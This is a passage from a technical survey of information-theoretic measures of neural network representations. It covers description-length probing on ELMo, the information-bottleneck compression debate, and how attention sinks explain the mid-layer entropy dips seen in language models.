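where the average E is over weights drawn from β. The KL divergence is the cost of the weights, and the other term is the cost of the labels. With a standard normal prior, a weight costs nothing if β leaves it at the prior. If β narrows it to a standard deviation of 0.01 around zero, it costs 5.9 bits. Training makes a weight precise only when this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weight.

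Alice sends a random draw from β, which would normally take more bits than the KL divergence. But Bob can work out which random bits she used to make the draw, so the code length excludes them. This is called the bits-back argument.

The online code is easier to implement because it only involves training an ordinary probe several times. The variational code needs a different kind of probe, but shows how large a probe the task requires. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours removing whole units, so their probes shrank during training.

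The online and variational codes do not always give similar lengths. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier found that image classifiers compressed labels well with the online code and poorly with the variational one. On ELMo, Voita and Titov got similar lengths from both, and speculate that the earlier difference came from the particular variational method Blier and Ollivier used.

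### Real tags against random tags

The main experiment repeats Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech test on ELMo, including the control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag. The training set had 950,028 labels, and the probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Encoding the labels with the uniform code would take more than 5,000 kilobits. Each cell gives the result for real tags, then for random ones.

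| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on the random control tags than on the real tags, but the random tags take 1.6 to 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov write that the codes for the random tags are at least twice as long, but this is true only at layers 1 and 2, where they are more than five times as long.

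The likely reason is that the probe has to memorise random tags word by word, so it predicts them badly when it has little data, whereas real tags follow patterns that carry over to unfamiliar words. By the end of training, the probe has seen most of the common words, and final accuracy no longer reflects how the probe learned the tags.

The variational probes also differed in size. For the real tags at layer 1, training cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

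### Stability across probe sizes and seeds

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At the embedding layer, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code was shorter for the real tags with all ten. The online code for real tags ranged from 87 to 96 kilobits at layer 1 and from 107 to 116 at layer 2, so it was shorter at layer 1 for every probe.

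The code lengths for random tags were much less stable. At layer 1 the online code ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits, and the smallest probes, which are worst at memorising, gave the longest codes. So the ranking of real and random tags was the same across probe sizes, but a ratio such as "five times longer" depended on the size of the probe.

Accuracy also depended on the random seed. Layer 1 scored higher than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% vs. 97.31%) but lower with another (97.38% vs. 97.48%). The code lengths differed clearly between the layers across five seeds.

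### Trained networks against random ones

Voita and Titov also measured code lengths for ELMo and its partly random copy on seven tasks, including labelling phrases (constituents), deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference) and naming the relation between two nouns. The table gives first-layer error rates, converted from accuracies, and online code lengths in kilobits.

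| Task | Error, trained / random (%) | Code, embeddings | Code, trained | Code, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2.2 / 4.3 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Constituents | 13.6 / 22.4 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Dependency labels | 6.0 / 9.7 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Named entities | 5.0 / 6.5 | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 8.1 / 15.6 | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Coreference | 7.1 / 9.3 | 60 | 51 | 65 |
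| Relations | 24.8 / 30.9 | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

The random copy's code is 27% to 90% longer, depending on the task, and its error rate is 25% to 95% higher. The part-of-speech accuracies look close, although the probe makes almost twice as many errors on the random copy. Reporting error rates instead of accuracies would therefore give much of the apparent advantage of code length here. The control tasks are better evidence for the method because code length reversed a misleading result there.

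Voita and Titov also conclude that context helps the random network less than half as much as the trained one. They base this on compression, which is the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the actual code. For part of speech, compression is 24.5 at the embeddings, 38.5 in the random copy and 58.8 in the trained network, so the random copy gets 41% of the trained network's gain over the embeddings. Measured in bits, the random copy saves 168 kilobits over the embeddings and the trained network saves 270, which raises the share to 62%. With the variational code, the random copy's share is 59% even when the gain is measured by compression.

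Coreference is also an exception to the general pattern. The online code is longer for the random copy than for the embeddings, and at layer 2 the variational code is slightly longer for the trained network (56.8 kilobits) than for the random copy (54.3 kilobits).

### The size of the dataset

A code length is a total over a particular dataset, and adding data can change which representation has the shorter code. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed this on the same ELMo tagging task, with the same probe. The embedding layer's code was 12% shorter than layer 1's with 461 labels, but 76% longer with 474,838. Probes learn something from the embeddings quickly, but they level off at a higher loss than probes on layer 1.

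The paper also gives a theoretical example in which each input is a string of d random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of bits in some fixed, unknown subset are 1. One representation is the string itself. The other is a single bit that equals the label 90% of the time. Encoding the labels using the single bit takes about 0.47 bits per label, however much data there is. With the string, a probe that can solve linear equations predicts little better than chance until it has seen about d examples, and then makes no more errors. If d is 100, encoding the labels using the string takes about 100 bits in total, so the single bit gives the shorter code only up to roughly 210 labels.

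As an alternative, Whitney and colleagues propose surplus description length. The researcher picks a loss ε that counts as solving the task, and adds up only the loss above it:

SDL = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples. With ε at 0.6 bits in the example of A and B, the last block adds nothing, and the surplus is 240 bits for A and 420 for B. More data would not change these figures as long as the loss stayed below 0.6.

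On ELMo, with a tolerance ε of 0.1, the surplus was 2,765 for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. With only 461 labels, no layer reached the tolerance, and the method returned lower bounds instead of a ranking, which is an improvement for small datasets. However, the result now depends on ε, and a loose tolerance can favour a representation from which probes learn quickly but never well.

### Blocks, training and probe family

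The comparison also depends on how the data are divided into blocks. If Alice sent the first 400 items of the example with the uniform code and only then trained a probe, A and B would both take 800 + 300 = 1,100 bits.

Voita and Titov used the same schedule throughout. The first block is 0.1% of the data, and each later step roughly doubles the amount sent. In the main experiment, the first block accounts for only about 5 of layer 1's 96 kilobits. The relations task has 6,851 training examples, so the first probe is trained on about seven. This may be why the two codes differ more on this task than on the other six. For the embeddings, they give 15.9 and 11.5 kilobits.

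Small blocks also make the result sensitive to how the probe is trained. A probe trained on few examples easily becomes overconfident, which adds many bits to the code length without necessarily changing the probe's accuracy. All ten probes in the stability test used the same optimiser and learning rate, so the test covers probe size but not training settings. The standard probes used the loss on 40,117 separate development labels to decide when to stop training. If the online probes did the same, Bob would need those labels too, and the code length does not include them. Whitney and colleagues note that on small datasets the code length varies with the order of the examples, and they average over resampled datasets to reduce this variation.

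Code length, like V-information, depends on the probe family. If the label is whether two bits differ, a linear probe needs one bit per label however many examples it is trained on, while a small neural network soon needs almost none. All ten of Voita and Titov's probes had at least one hidden layer, so their stability results do not extend to linear probes, and they did not directly compare linear probes with probes that have hidden layers.

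Hewitt and Liang's linear probe allows an indirect comparison, since it used the same ELMo model and corpus. Its accuracy was slightly higher at layer 1, which agrees with the code lengths, but its selectivity was higher at layer 2. The ratio of the online code length for random tags to that for real tags is also higher at layer 2, at 6.2 against 5.4 at layer 1, so the disagreement has little to do with linear probes. Both real and random tags are easier to learn from layer 1.

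### Whether the extra bits measure the probe

Voita and Titov treat the part of the online code above the final cross-entropy as the cost of the probe. This is intuitive, because Bob ends up with the probe, but every bit he receives encodes a label and none encodes a weight. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, worked out when the interpretation holds. For training without randomness, they prove that on average

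L_online − L_final ≥ H(θ | inputs) + KL(P ‖ Q_online).

Here H(θ | inputs) is the entropy of the trained weights when the inputs are fixed and the labels vary. The KL divergence measures how far the predictions made during training were from the true label probabilities. The number of extra bits is therefore an upper limit on the entropy of the weights, and slow or inefficient learning also increases it.

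The proof requires the final network to give the training labels at least as much probability as an observer could by inferring them from only the inputs and final weights. This condition fails if the network fits the labels badly, or if it memorises them so thoroughly that an observer could almost recover them from its weights. In probing, the first could happen with a linear probe on a hard property, and the second with a large probe on random tags.

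Yang and colleagues tested image classifiers rather than probes. Across 540 networks on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the extra bits correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. On the harder CIFAR-100, three of 99 networks had a negative value, which cannot be a number of bits required. All three fitted their training data poorly, with accuracies below 25%.

### Applications, and ease against use

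Researchers have used code length mostly to grade how hard features are to extract. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) describes a classifier that learned several artificial features from 200,000 examples. The classifier's final error was below 7.5% on every feature, but the code lengths differed enough to rank the features by difficulty. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) applies the online code to representations after an attempt to remove demographic information. A long code means that the chosen probe has trouble recovering the information, though another kind of probe might recover it.

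Heidenreich and Williams (2022), in *EigenNoise*, tested word vectors built from a formula for word frequencies, without any pre-training text. With the vectors frozen, the codes were long. When training also adjusted the vectors, the code lengths more than halved and approached those of GloVe, a set of vectors learned from a large corpus. For one version of the vectors, part-of-speech accuracy rose from 64.3% to 89.5%, compared with 91.5% for GloVe. However, once training changes the vectors, the code length measures how good a starting point they are rather than what they originally held.

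*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) used a description-length probe to help test methods that highlight the parts of a text a model relied on.

A short code is no better evidence than high accuracy that the network uses the information. The embeddings and random networks above give short codes for many labels without having learned to use those labels.

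Ease of extraction may still help predict which features a network will use after further training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) compares the code length of the feature that fine-tuning is meant to teach with that of a spurious feature that can substitute for it. Across six sentiment tasks on GPT-2, the spurious feature's code ranged from about a fifth of the length of the intended feature's code to 5.6 times its length. The standard deviation over five seeds was at most 8% of the mean, so probe noise cannot explain differences that large. The bias in the title is in which feature the model learns during fine-tuning. Testing whether the model already relied on either feature would require intervening on its activations.

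## Mutual information between layers, inputs and labels during training

A separate line of research uses mutual information to explain training. It needs no probe because it uses two variables that every classifier already has, the input X and the correct label Y. For each layer T, researchers estimate I(X; T) and I(T; Y) at many points during training and plot I(T; Y) against I(X; T) in what they call the information plane. A layer far to the right holds a lot of information about the input, and a layer near the top holds a lot about the label.

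The plot comes from the theory of the information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. In this theory, a good representation keeps whatever helps to predict the label and discards the rest. A network that tells cats from dogs needs only one bit about each picture, so an ideal layer would drop the background and the lighting. Formally, the best representation minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

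where β is how many bits about the input one bit about the label is worth. With β close to zero, the best choice is to map every input to the same point. A higher β makes it worthwhile to keep more, and the optimal representations for different values of β form a curve across the plane. No representation can lie above this curve, the bottleneck bound.

### The original experiment

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained a very small network on an artificial task, so that they knew the true distribution of inputs and labels. Each input was a string of 12 binary digits, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns, and the pattern almost fully determined a binary label. The layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. All but the last layer used the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1.

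To estimate mutual information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and replaced each neuron's output with its bin number. A layer of three neurons then has 27,000 possible states. They ran all 4,096 patterns through the network, counted how often each state occurred with each pattern and label, and calculated both quantities from the counts. They repeated this with 50 random initialisations.

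The 50 networks followed similar paths. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. For the remaining thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. Later papers call these the fitting phase and the compression phase. Information about the label mostly kept rising during compression when the networks trained on 85% of the patterns, but when they trained on only 5%, compression also removed information about the label, which looked like overfitting.

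Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data. After about 350 epochs, the average update became smaller than the random variation in updates between batches. They argued that the weights then moved randomly among settings with a low training error, and that this erased irrelevant details of the input. They also found that the trained layers lay very close to the bottleneck bound, and suggested that compression is largely why deep networks don't overfit.

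### Why the estimate depends on the bins

The network contains no randomness once its weights are fixed, and tanh never maps two different numbers to the same output. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that different inputs therefore produce different activations for all but a negligible set of weights. Each layer's activations identify the input pattern exactly, so I(X; T) is 12 bits throughout training. With continuous inputs, it is infinite. The same property made mutual information useless for comparing BERT's layers.

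The quantity that fell in the experiment was the information between the input and the bin numbers. Since the input determines the bins, nothing about them remains uncertain once the input is known:

I(X; Bin(T)) = H(Bin(T)) − H(Bin(T) | X) = H(Bin(T)).

The horizontal axis of the plot is therefore just the entropy of how the inputs are spread over the bins.

As an example, a single neuron computes tanh(wx) for eight equally likely inputs (−4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4), and its output is sorted into eight equal bins between −1 and 1. The table shows only the positive inputs because the negative ones mirror them.

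| Input | Output, w = 0.25 | Bin | Output, w = 1 | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.245 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.762 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.462 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.964 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.635 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.995 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.762 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.75 to 1 |

With the small weight, each input falls into its own bin and the estimate is 3 bits. Training usually makes weights larger. With w = 1, the neuron saturates, all eight inputs fall into the two outermost bins, and the estimate drops to 1 bit. The eight outputs are still distinct, though, and the next layer receives them at full precision. With 500 bins instead of eight, the estimate would be 3 bits for both weights.

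Goldfeld and colleagues found the same thing in the original network, where the curves approach a constant 12 bits as the bins shrink. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, used bins as fine as the computer's number format, and most layers stayed at 12 bits. When they packed the bins more tightly near −1 and 1, where tanh saturates, compression disappeared from most layers.

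### Activation functions and generalisation

Saxe and colleagues tested the theory's main claims. They first reproduced the compression phase with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Two other estimators, one based on kernel densities and one on distances between neighbouring activations, also showed compression with tanh and none with ReLU. Softsign, which saturates more gently than tanh at both ends, compressed modestly. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, did not compress.

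Their results on larger networks are less clear. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, the main text reports that tanh networks compressed, but a figure caption reports no compression except in the final layer.

Saxe and colleagues also found that compression was neither necessary for good generalisation nor enough to ensure it. They trained linear networks, for which they could calculate mutual information exactly after adding noise to the activations. One generalised well and another overfitted badly, but neither compressed. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed but still overfitted somewhat.

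The evidence also went against the explanation based on random updates. When Saxe and colleagues used the whole training set for every update, which removes the randomness, tanh networks compressed about as much as they did with random updates. The shift from large average updates to mostly random ones also occurred in ReLU networks that never compressed.

In line with part of the original intuition, a linear network can lose information about irrelevant inputs. In a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, the network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, even though its total information about the input increased. The fall happened while the network was learning the task, with no separate compression phase.

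### Noise that belongs to the network

Adding noise to the activations makes mutual information finite and dependent on the weights, but Saxe and colleagues added it only for the analysis. Their paper illustrates the problem with a simple network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1 give the same output as w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3. If the input and the added noise are both normally distributed with a variance of one, the middle value carries 1.66 bits about the input in the first network and 0.5 bits in the second. The two networks behave identically, so this difference is unrelated to how well they generalise.

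Goldfeld and colleagues instead made noise part of the network by adding a random number to every hidden neuron's output during both training and use, so later layers received the noisy values. Small amounts of noise hardly changed performance. On MNIST, a network without noise made 50 validation errors on average, compared with 51 at a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and 2,200 at 0.5.

Knowing the noise distribution also helped them estimate mutual information. The noise turns each activation into a small Gaussian cloud centred on it, so the layer's distribution is a mixture of these clouds, and they estimated the mixture's entropy by simulation. The error provably shrinks as the number of samples grows, but the number needed rises exponentially with the number of neurons. Even for the tiny tanh network, guaranteeing the accuracy would have required four billion samples. They used four million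 after checking that more didn't change the result.

The tanh network still compressed when measured with this better-defined quantity. In its three-neuron layer, information rose until epoch 28 as the clouds moved apart, then fell from around epoch 80 as the clouds gathered by class in opposite corners. Clouds from the same class overlapped, so it was no longer possible to tell from the noisy activation which input had produced it. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that clustering causes compression, and that the binned entropy in earlier papers had also been measuring clustering.

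To test this, they trained the network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which prevented most neurons from saturating. The clusters and the compression both disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. A difference of one percentage point on a toy task is weak evidence that compression hurts, but the result counts against the claim that networks need compression to generalise. In the network without the penalty, the test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200 while two of the layers were still compressing.

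Goldfeld and colleagues also correct Saxe and colleagues by showing that saturation is only one way to produce clusters. They observed compression in a linear version of the network and built a two-neuron example with leaky ReLU, which never saturates. The choice of activation function therefore affects how likely compression is but does not determine whether it happens.

However, binned entropy measures clustering poorly in wide layers. In their MNIST network, even with only two bins per neuron, almost every one of 10,000 images had its own combination of bins, so the entropy of every layer stayed near its maximum throughout training. They could detect clustering only by looking at individual neurons or at the distances between activations.

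The dispute also led researchers to try many other estimators. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review, cites work with adaptive estimators that reports compression, as well as studies using trained neural estimators and matrix-based entropy. A 2018 version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's paper, included in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), still claims two distinct phases and layers that end up very close to the bound. A better estimator cannot settle the dispute for a deterministic tanh network, because the true mutual information does not change during training. Each estimator's own bins or noise set the scale at which two activations count as the same.

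### How much information a sample can guarantee

In the toy experiment, researchers could run every possible input through the network. With real images or text they have only a sample, and McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a sample can guarantee very little. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a number that, whatever the underlying distribution, is below the true mutual information with at least 99% probability. Then for any distribution, and any N of at least 50, the method will with at least 96% probability return no more than

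2 ln N + 5 nats.

The ceiling is about 34 bits with 10,000 samples and about 47 bits with a million. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. A related result for KL divergence gives a lower ceiling of ln N.

The proof uses the birthday problem. If a distribution is spread so thinly that N samples from it contain no repeats, those samples look like N samples from a distribution over only a modest multiple of N² values, where repeats would also be rare. The second distribution has an entropy of only about 2 ln N plus a constant, so a method that must never overestimate entropy can't return more than that for either. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to it.

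McAllester and Stratos applied this to MINE, a popular method that trains a neural network to maximise a lower bound on mutual information. They found an error in the inventors' proof, which had claimed a guarantee that required far fewer samples.

The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution, so it doesn't rule out methods that assume something about the data, or estimates that come with no guarantee. McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating two entropies separately, each by minimising a cross-entropy, and subtracting one from the other. The result may be too high or too low, but it can be large. The ceiling doesn't limit ordinary probing, where the labels rarely have more than a few bits of entropy, but it matters when the variable is a whole image or a long passage of text.

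### Following tokens through a transformer

Studies of language models have mostly dealt with this by measuring something smaller than the whole text. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, compared transformers trained to translate, to predict the next word from left to right, and to fill in masked words. They tracked information about individual tokens across layers rather than over training. Binning every dimension of the activations was impractical, so they clustered the activations and used the cluster numbers instead of bins.

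In the left-to-right model, information about earlier text decreased with depth while information about the next token increased. The masked-word model first lost part of each token's identity as it took in context, then recovered it in the top layers. This recovery doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the inequality doesn't apply to a single position. Both patterns fit what the models had to output, which was the next token for the left-to-right model and the token at the same position for the masked-word model.

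### Language-model training as lossy compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, brought the information plane to large language models and to training over trillions of tokens. They argue that a language model is a lossy compression of its training data, much as a JPEG file discards colour differences that people barely notice. Clustering the activations at every layer and checkpoint would have been too expensive, so they used an estimator that needs only one pass through the text:

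1. Scale each activation to length one, so that only its direction matters.
2. Draw 100 random reference directions, and use a softmax to turn the activation's similarity to each into 100 probabilities.
3. Average these probabilities over all the tokens in the sample and calculate the entropy, as a fraction of its maximum.
4. Do the same for the occurrences of each token separately, and subtract the weighted average of those entropies from the total.

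The result is the mutual information between the token and a reference direction drawn at random with those probabilities, so the method effectively combines binning with noise. This estimate can't exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however much information the activation holds. The highest value for the current token in any of the finished models was 0.15 of the maximum, or about one bit. The activations contain far more than that, since Nikolaou and colleagues could reconstruct whole prompts from them. When the estimate falls, activations for different tokens have come to point in more similar directions, but the model may not have lost any information about the tokens.

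Conklin and colleagues applied the estimator to 10,000 passages of web text at successive checkpoints of OLMo2, a family of openly released models. X was the current token or the last two to four tokens, and Y was the same number of tokens that followed. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, information about the following tokens rose first, and information about the input then fell at around the time the training loss began to level off. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with 50 reference directions and with two other kinds of text.

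The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted away from the bound. Conklin and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to compress so much data. In the Pythia family, however, the 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's much smaller training set, which makes the effect of model size hard to separate from the effect of the amount of data.

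### How close the models are to the bound

The claim that training approaches optimal compression depends on how the bound is defined. Conklin and colleagues could not compute the bottleneck curve for full-sized vocabularies, so they used the line I(X; Z) = I(Y; Z) as the bound, where Z is the activations. They define a model's "optimality" as I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z), which equals 1 on the line.

The line follows from the data-processing inequality only if X includes everything the activation depends on. The current token alone is not enough, because the activation also depends on earlier tokens. An activation that stored only the previous token could help predict the next token and still carry no information about the current one. Its ratio would have no upper limit, so with short contexts a ratio near 1 does not establish that compression is optimal.

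The estimator biases the ratio towards 1 as contexts get longer. If every three-token sequence in the sample occurs only once, each separate entropy in step 4 comes from a single activation, and their average is the same whether the activations are grouped by the tokens before or after. The ratio is then exactly 1 for any model, including an untrained one. Conklin and colleagues found that models came closer to the bound as the context grew, and took this as a sign that training favours representing tokens in context, but sparse data would produce the same trend. They treat four-token estimates as noisy, and report that estimates for shorter contexts begin to settle by 5,000 passages. Sparsity alone wouldn't explain changes over training, since the text stays the same.

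### Correlations with performance

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 finished models from six families by their average score on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The table gives Spearman rank correlations. The first three measures are calculated for single tokens.

| Measure | Correlation with performance | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 | 0.006 |
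| Information about the next token | 0.08 | 0.575 |
| Ratio of next-token to current-token information | 0.52 | below 0.001 |
| Information about which of two answers people preferred | 0.76 | below 0.001 |

The ratio predicts performance moderately well, although it was measured on ordinary web text unrelated to the benchmarks. Most of its predictive power seems to come from information about the current token, since information about the next token hardly correlates with performance. The ratio doesn't predict instruction following (0.07).

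Preference information, the strongest predictor, has little to do with compression. Conklin and colleagues measured it using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which raters had preferred. They note that the preferred answer was often more relevant or correct. A model whose activations separate good answers from bad ones would probably do well on benchmarks, regardless of what its training had compressed.

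The correlations are also across models that differ in size, data and training method, and models from the same family are not independent observations. Conklin and colleagues calculated versions that control for the number of parameters, but they rely on the uncontrolled ones in their discussion. They propose using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, and leave testing this to future work.

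## Entropy of the activations at each layer

Conklin and colleagues compared activations with random reference directions, whereas matrix-based entropy takes its directions from the activations themselves. Researchers have used matrix-based entropy to argue that language models compress text in their middle layers, though much of that apparent compression comes from a single vector with a very large norm.

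### Computing matrix-based entropy

The calculation for one layer has four steps:

1. Stack the layer's N activations as the rows of a matrix Z, with one column for each of the D dimensions.
2. Compute K = ZZᵀ, which holds the inner product of every pair of rows.
3. Find the eigenvalues of K and divide each by their sum, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on.
4. Take the entropy of the shares, S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

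Each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the activations along one direction. If four tokens have orthogonal vectors of equal length, each direction accounts for a quarter of the total and the entropy is 2 bits. If all four vectors point the same way, the entropy is zero. The maximum is log₂ of N or D, whichever is smaller.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula and also defines a family of related entropies. One of them, −log₂ Σ pᵢ², takes less compute because it doesn't require the eigenvalues. Σ pᵢ² equals the sum of the squared entries of K divided by the square of its trace.

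The shares add up to one, but they are not probabilities. A layer that shrinks its activations a thousandfold along most directions has very low entropy, but a later layer could undo the shrinking, apart from rounding errors. "Compression" in this literature means only that the activations concentrate along a few directions.

### One prompt or many, and effective rank

Skean and colleagues apply the formula at two levels. For prompt entropy, the rows of Z are the token vectors of a single prompt. For dataset entropy, each row is the average of the token vectors in a different prompt.

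Prompt entropy and dataset entropy can change in opposite directions. Let u and v be orthogonal vectors of equal length. If one prompt produces u then v, and another produces v then u, each has a prompt entropy of 1 bit. The average vector is the same for both prompts, so the dataset entropy is zero. If the first prompt instead produces u twice and the second produces v twice, both prompt entropies are zero and the dataset entropy is 1 bit.

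Skean and colleagues offer a proof that, for randomly oriented data, high prompt entropy goes with high dataset entropy. But the proof leaves out step 3, the division by the sum of the eigenvalues. The prompt averages point in random directions in both cases they compare, and only their length differs between the cases. The division removes this difference, so for N prompts and a much larger number of dimensions, the dataset entropy is close to log₂ N in both cases.

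Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits gives an effective number of directions, which is 4 for the four orthogonal tokens. Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, is a similar number based on the singular values of Z, which are the square roots of K's eigenvalues. If the singular values are 2 and 1, their shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the effective rank is 1.89. Matrix-based entropy uses the eigenvalues, 4 and 1, whose shares are 4/5 and 1/5, and gives 1.65 directions.

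Squaring gives more weight to the larger singular values, so effective rank is always at least as large as the other number. Skean and colleagues' first theorem reverses this because its proof assumes that the singular values and their squares can both sum to one. This error doesn't affect their measurements. Both numbers estimate how many directions the tokens occupy for a single prompt, or how many the prompt averages occupy for a dataset.

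### The dip in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues tested the layers of several models as sources of text embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts. The models were Pythia and Llama 3, which process text from left to right; BERT, which sees the whole text at once; Mamba, which uses a recurrent design instead of attention; and LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 adapted for embeddings. They used 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB): ten on classifying texts, nine on rating the similarity of sentences, six on clustering, four on reranking search results and three on classifying pairs of texts.

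At least one intermediate layer did better than the last layer on nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

They also measured prompt entropy on Wikipedia articles. In Pythia-410M, it fell sharply in the middle layers and then rose again. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had deeper dips. The dip in Pythia-410M also deepened during training, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing.

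Their explanation resembles the information bottleneck. A model that predicts the next token from left to right discards unneeded detail in its middle layers, and what remains makes a good embedding. They found some support in vision models. AIM, which predicts the patches of an image in order, showed the same dip, and its accuracy peaked at intermediate layers. Four vision models trained in other ways grew steadily more accurate towards the last layer. The five models differ in more than their training objective, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

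The evidence that low entropy itself improves embeddings is weaker. Skean and colleagues report strong correlations between entropy and task scores in Pythia-410M, but these are across the layers of a single model. Neighbouring layers have similar values, so any two curves that bend near the middle will correlate. Three of their other measures, including how sharply the path through successive token vectors turns, correlated particularly strongly with performance. They also compared Llama 3 with two LLM2Vec models trained to improve its embeddings, and found that one had higher prompt entropy than Llama 3 and the other had lower.

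Their theory doesn't predict a benefit from low entropy either. One theorem bounds a measure of embedding quality by the Shannon entropy of the representation, which they describe as analogous to dataset entropy. On that argument, good embeddings need high dataset entropy, and we can't tell from low prompt entropy whether they have it.

### One very long vector

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace the dip to the first token, whose vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others in the middle layers of many language models. This token is usually a beginning-of-sequence marker. It can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same for every prompt.

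If one of the four orthogonal token vectors becomes 100 times longer, its squared length is 10,000 out of a total of 10,003, so its share is 0.9997 and each of the others has 0.0001. The entropy falls from 2 bits to about 0.004 bits. The other three vectors haven't changed, so a probe applied to any of them would perform exactly as before.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the total squared length of the rest. Let a be the fraction of R that lies along the first token's direction. The largest share is then at least

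p = (M + aR) / (M + R),

and with r non-zero eigenvalues, the entropy is at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(r − 1).

In the example, a is zero and the bound equals the true entropy. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the bound nearly matched the measured entropy, so the length of the first token's activation vector was enough to explain the dip in entropy there.

An attention head is called a sink head if it gives the first token at least 30% of its attention on average. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy, the proportion of sink heads and the length of the first token's vector in six models while the models processed 7,500 mathematics problems. All three measures changed abruptly at about the same layer. From one layer to the next, changes in the length of this vector correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy and at 0.58 with changes in the proportion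 of sink heads.

To test whether the long vector causes the dip, they removed the feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in the layers where the vector grows. In Llama 3 8B, this meant changing only the first layer:

| Llama 3 8B, middle layers | Unmodified | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, as reported | 0.02 bits | 0.4–0.5 bits |
| Proportion of sink heads | 0.85–1.0 | 0 |
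| Length of the first token's vector relative to the others | Over 100 times | At most 2 times |

In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the vector grows in more than one stage. Removing one stage weakened the dip in entropy, and removing all of them eliminated it. The link with attention sinks was less consistent, since the sinks sometimes persisted after the entropy had recovered.

It is unclear how complete the recovery was, because the paper gives these entropies in bits but also calls the plotted quantity "normalized entropy". If 0.5 is a fraction of the maximum, the tokens spread over many directions after the removal. If it is in bits, they still occupied only about 1.4 effective directions, and something besides the first token must have kept the entropy low.

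Skean and colleagues measured entropy before and after each block's output joined the residual stream, and found that most of the drop appeared only after the addition. The long vector would also explain this result, since it would stay in the residual stream and dominate every measurement there, but not the output of an individual block. This is a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that the residual connections filter out noise.

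### Removing the first token

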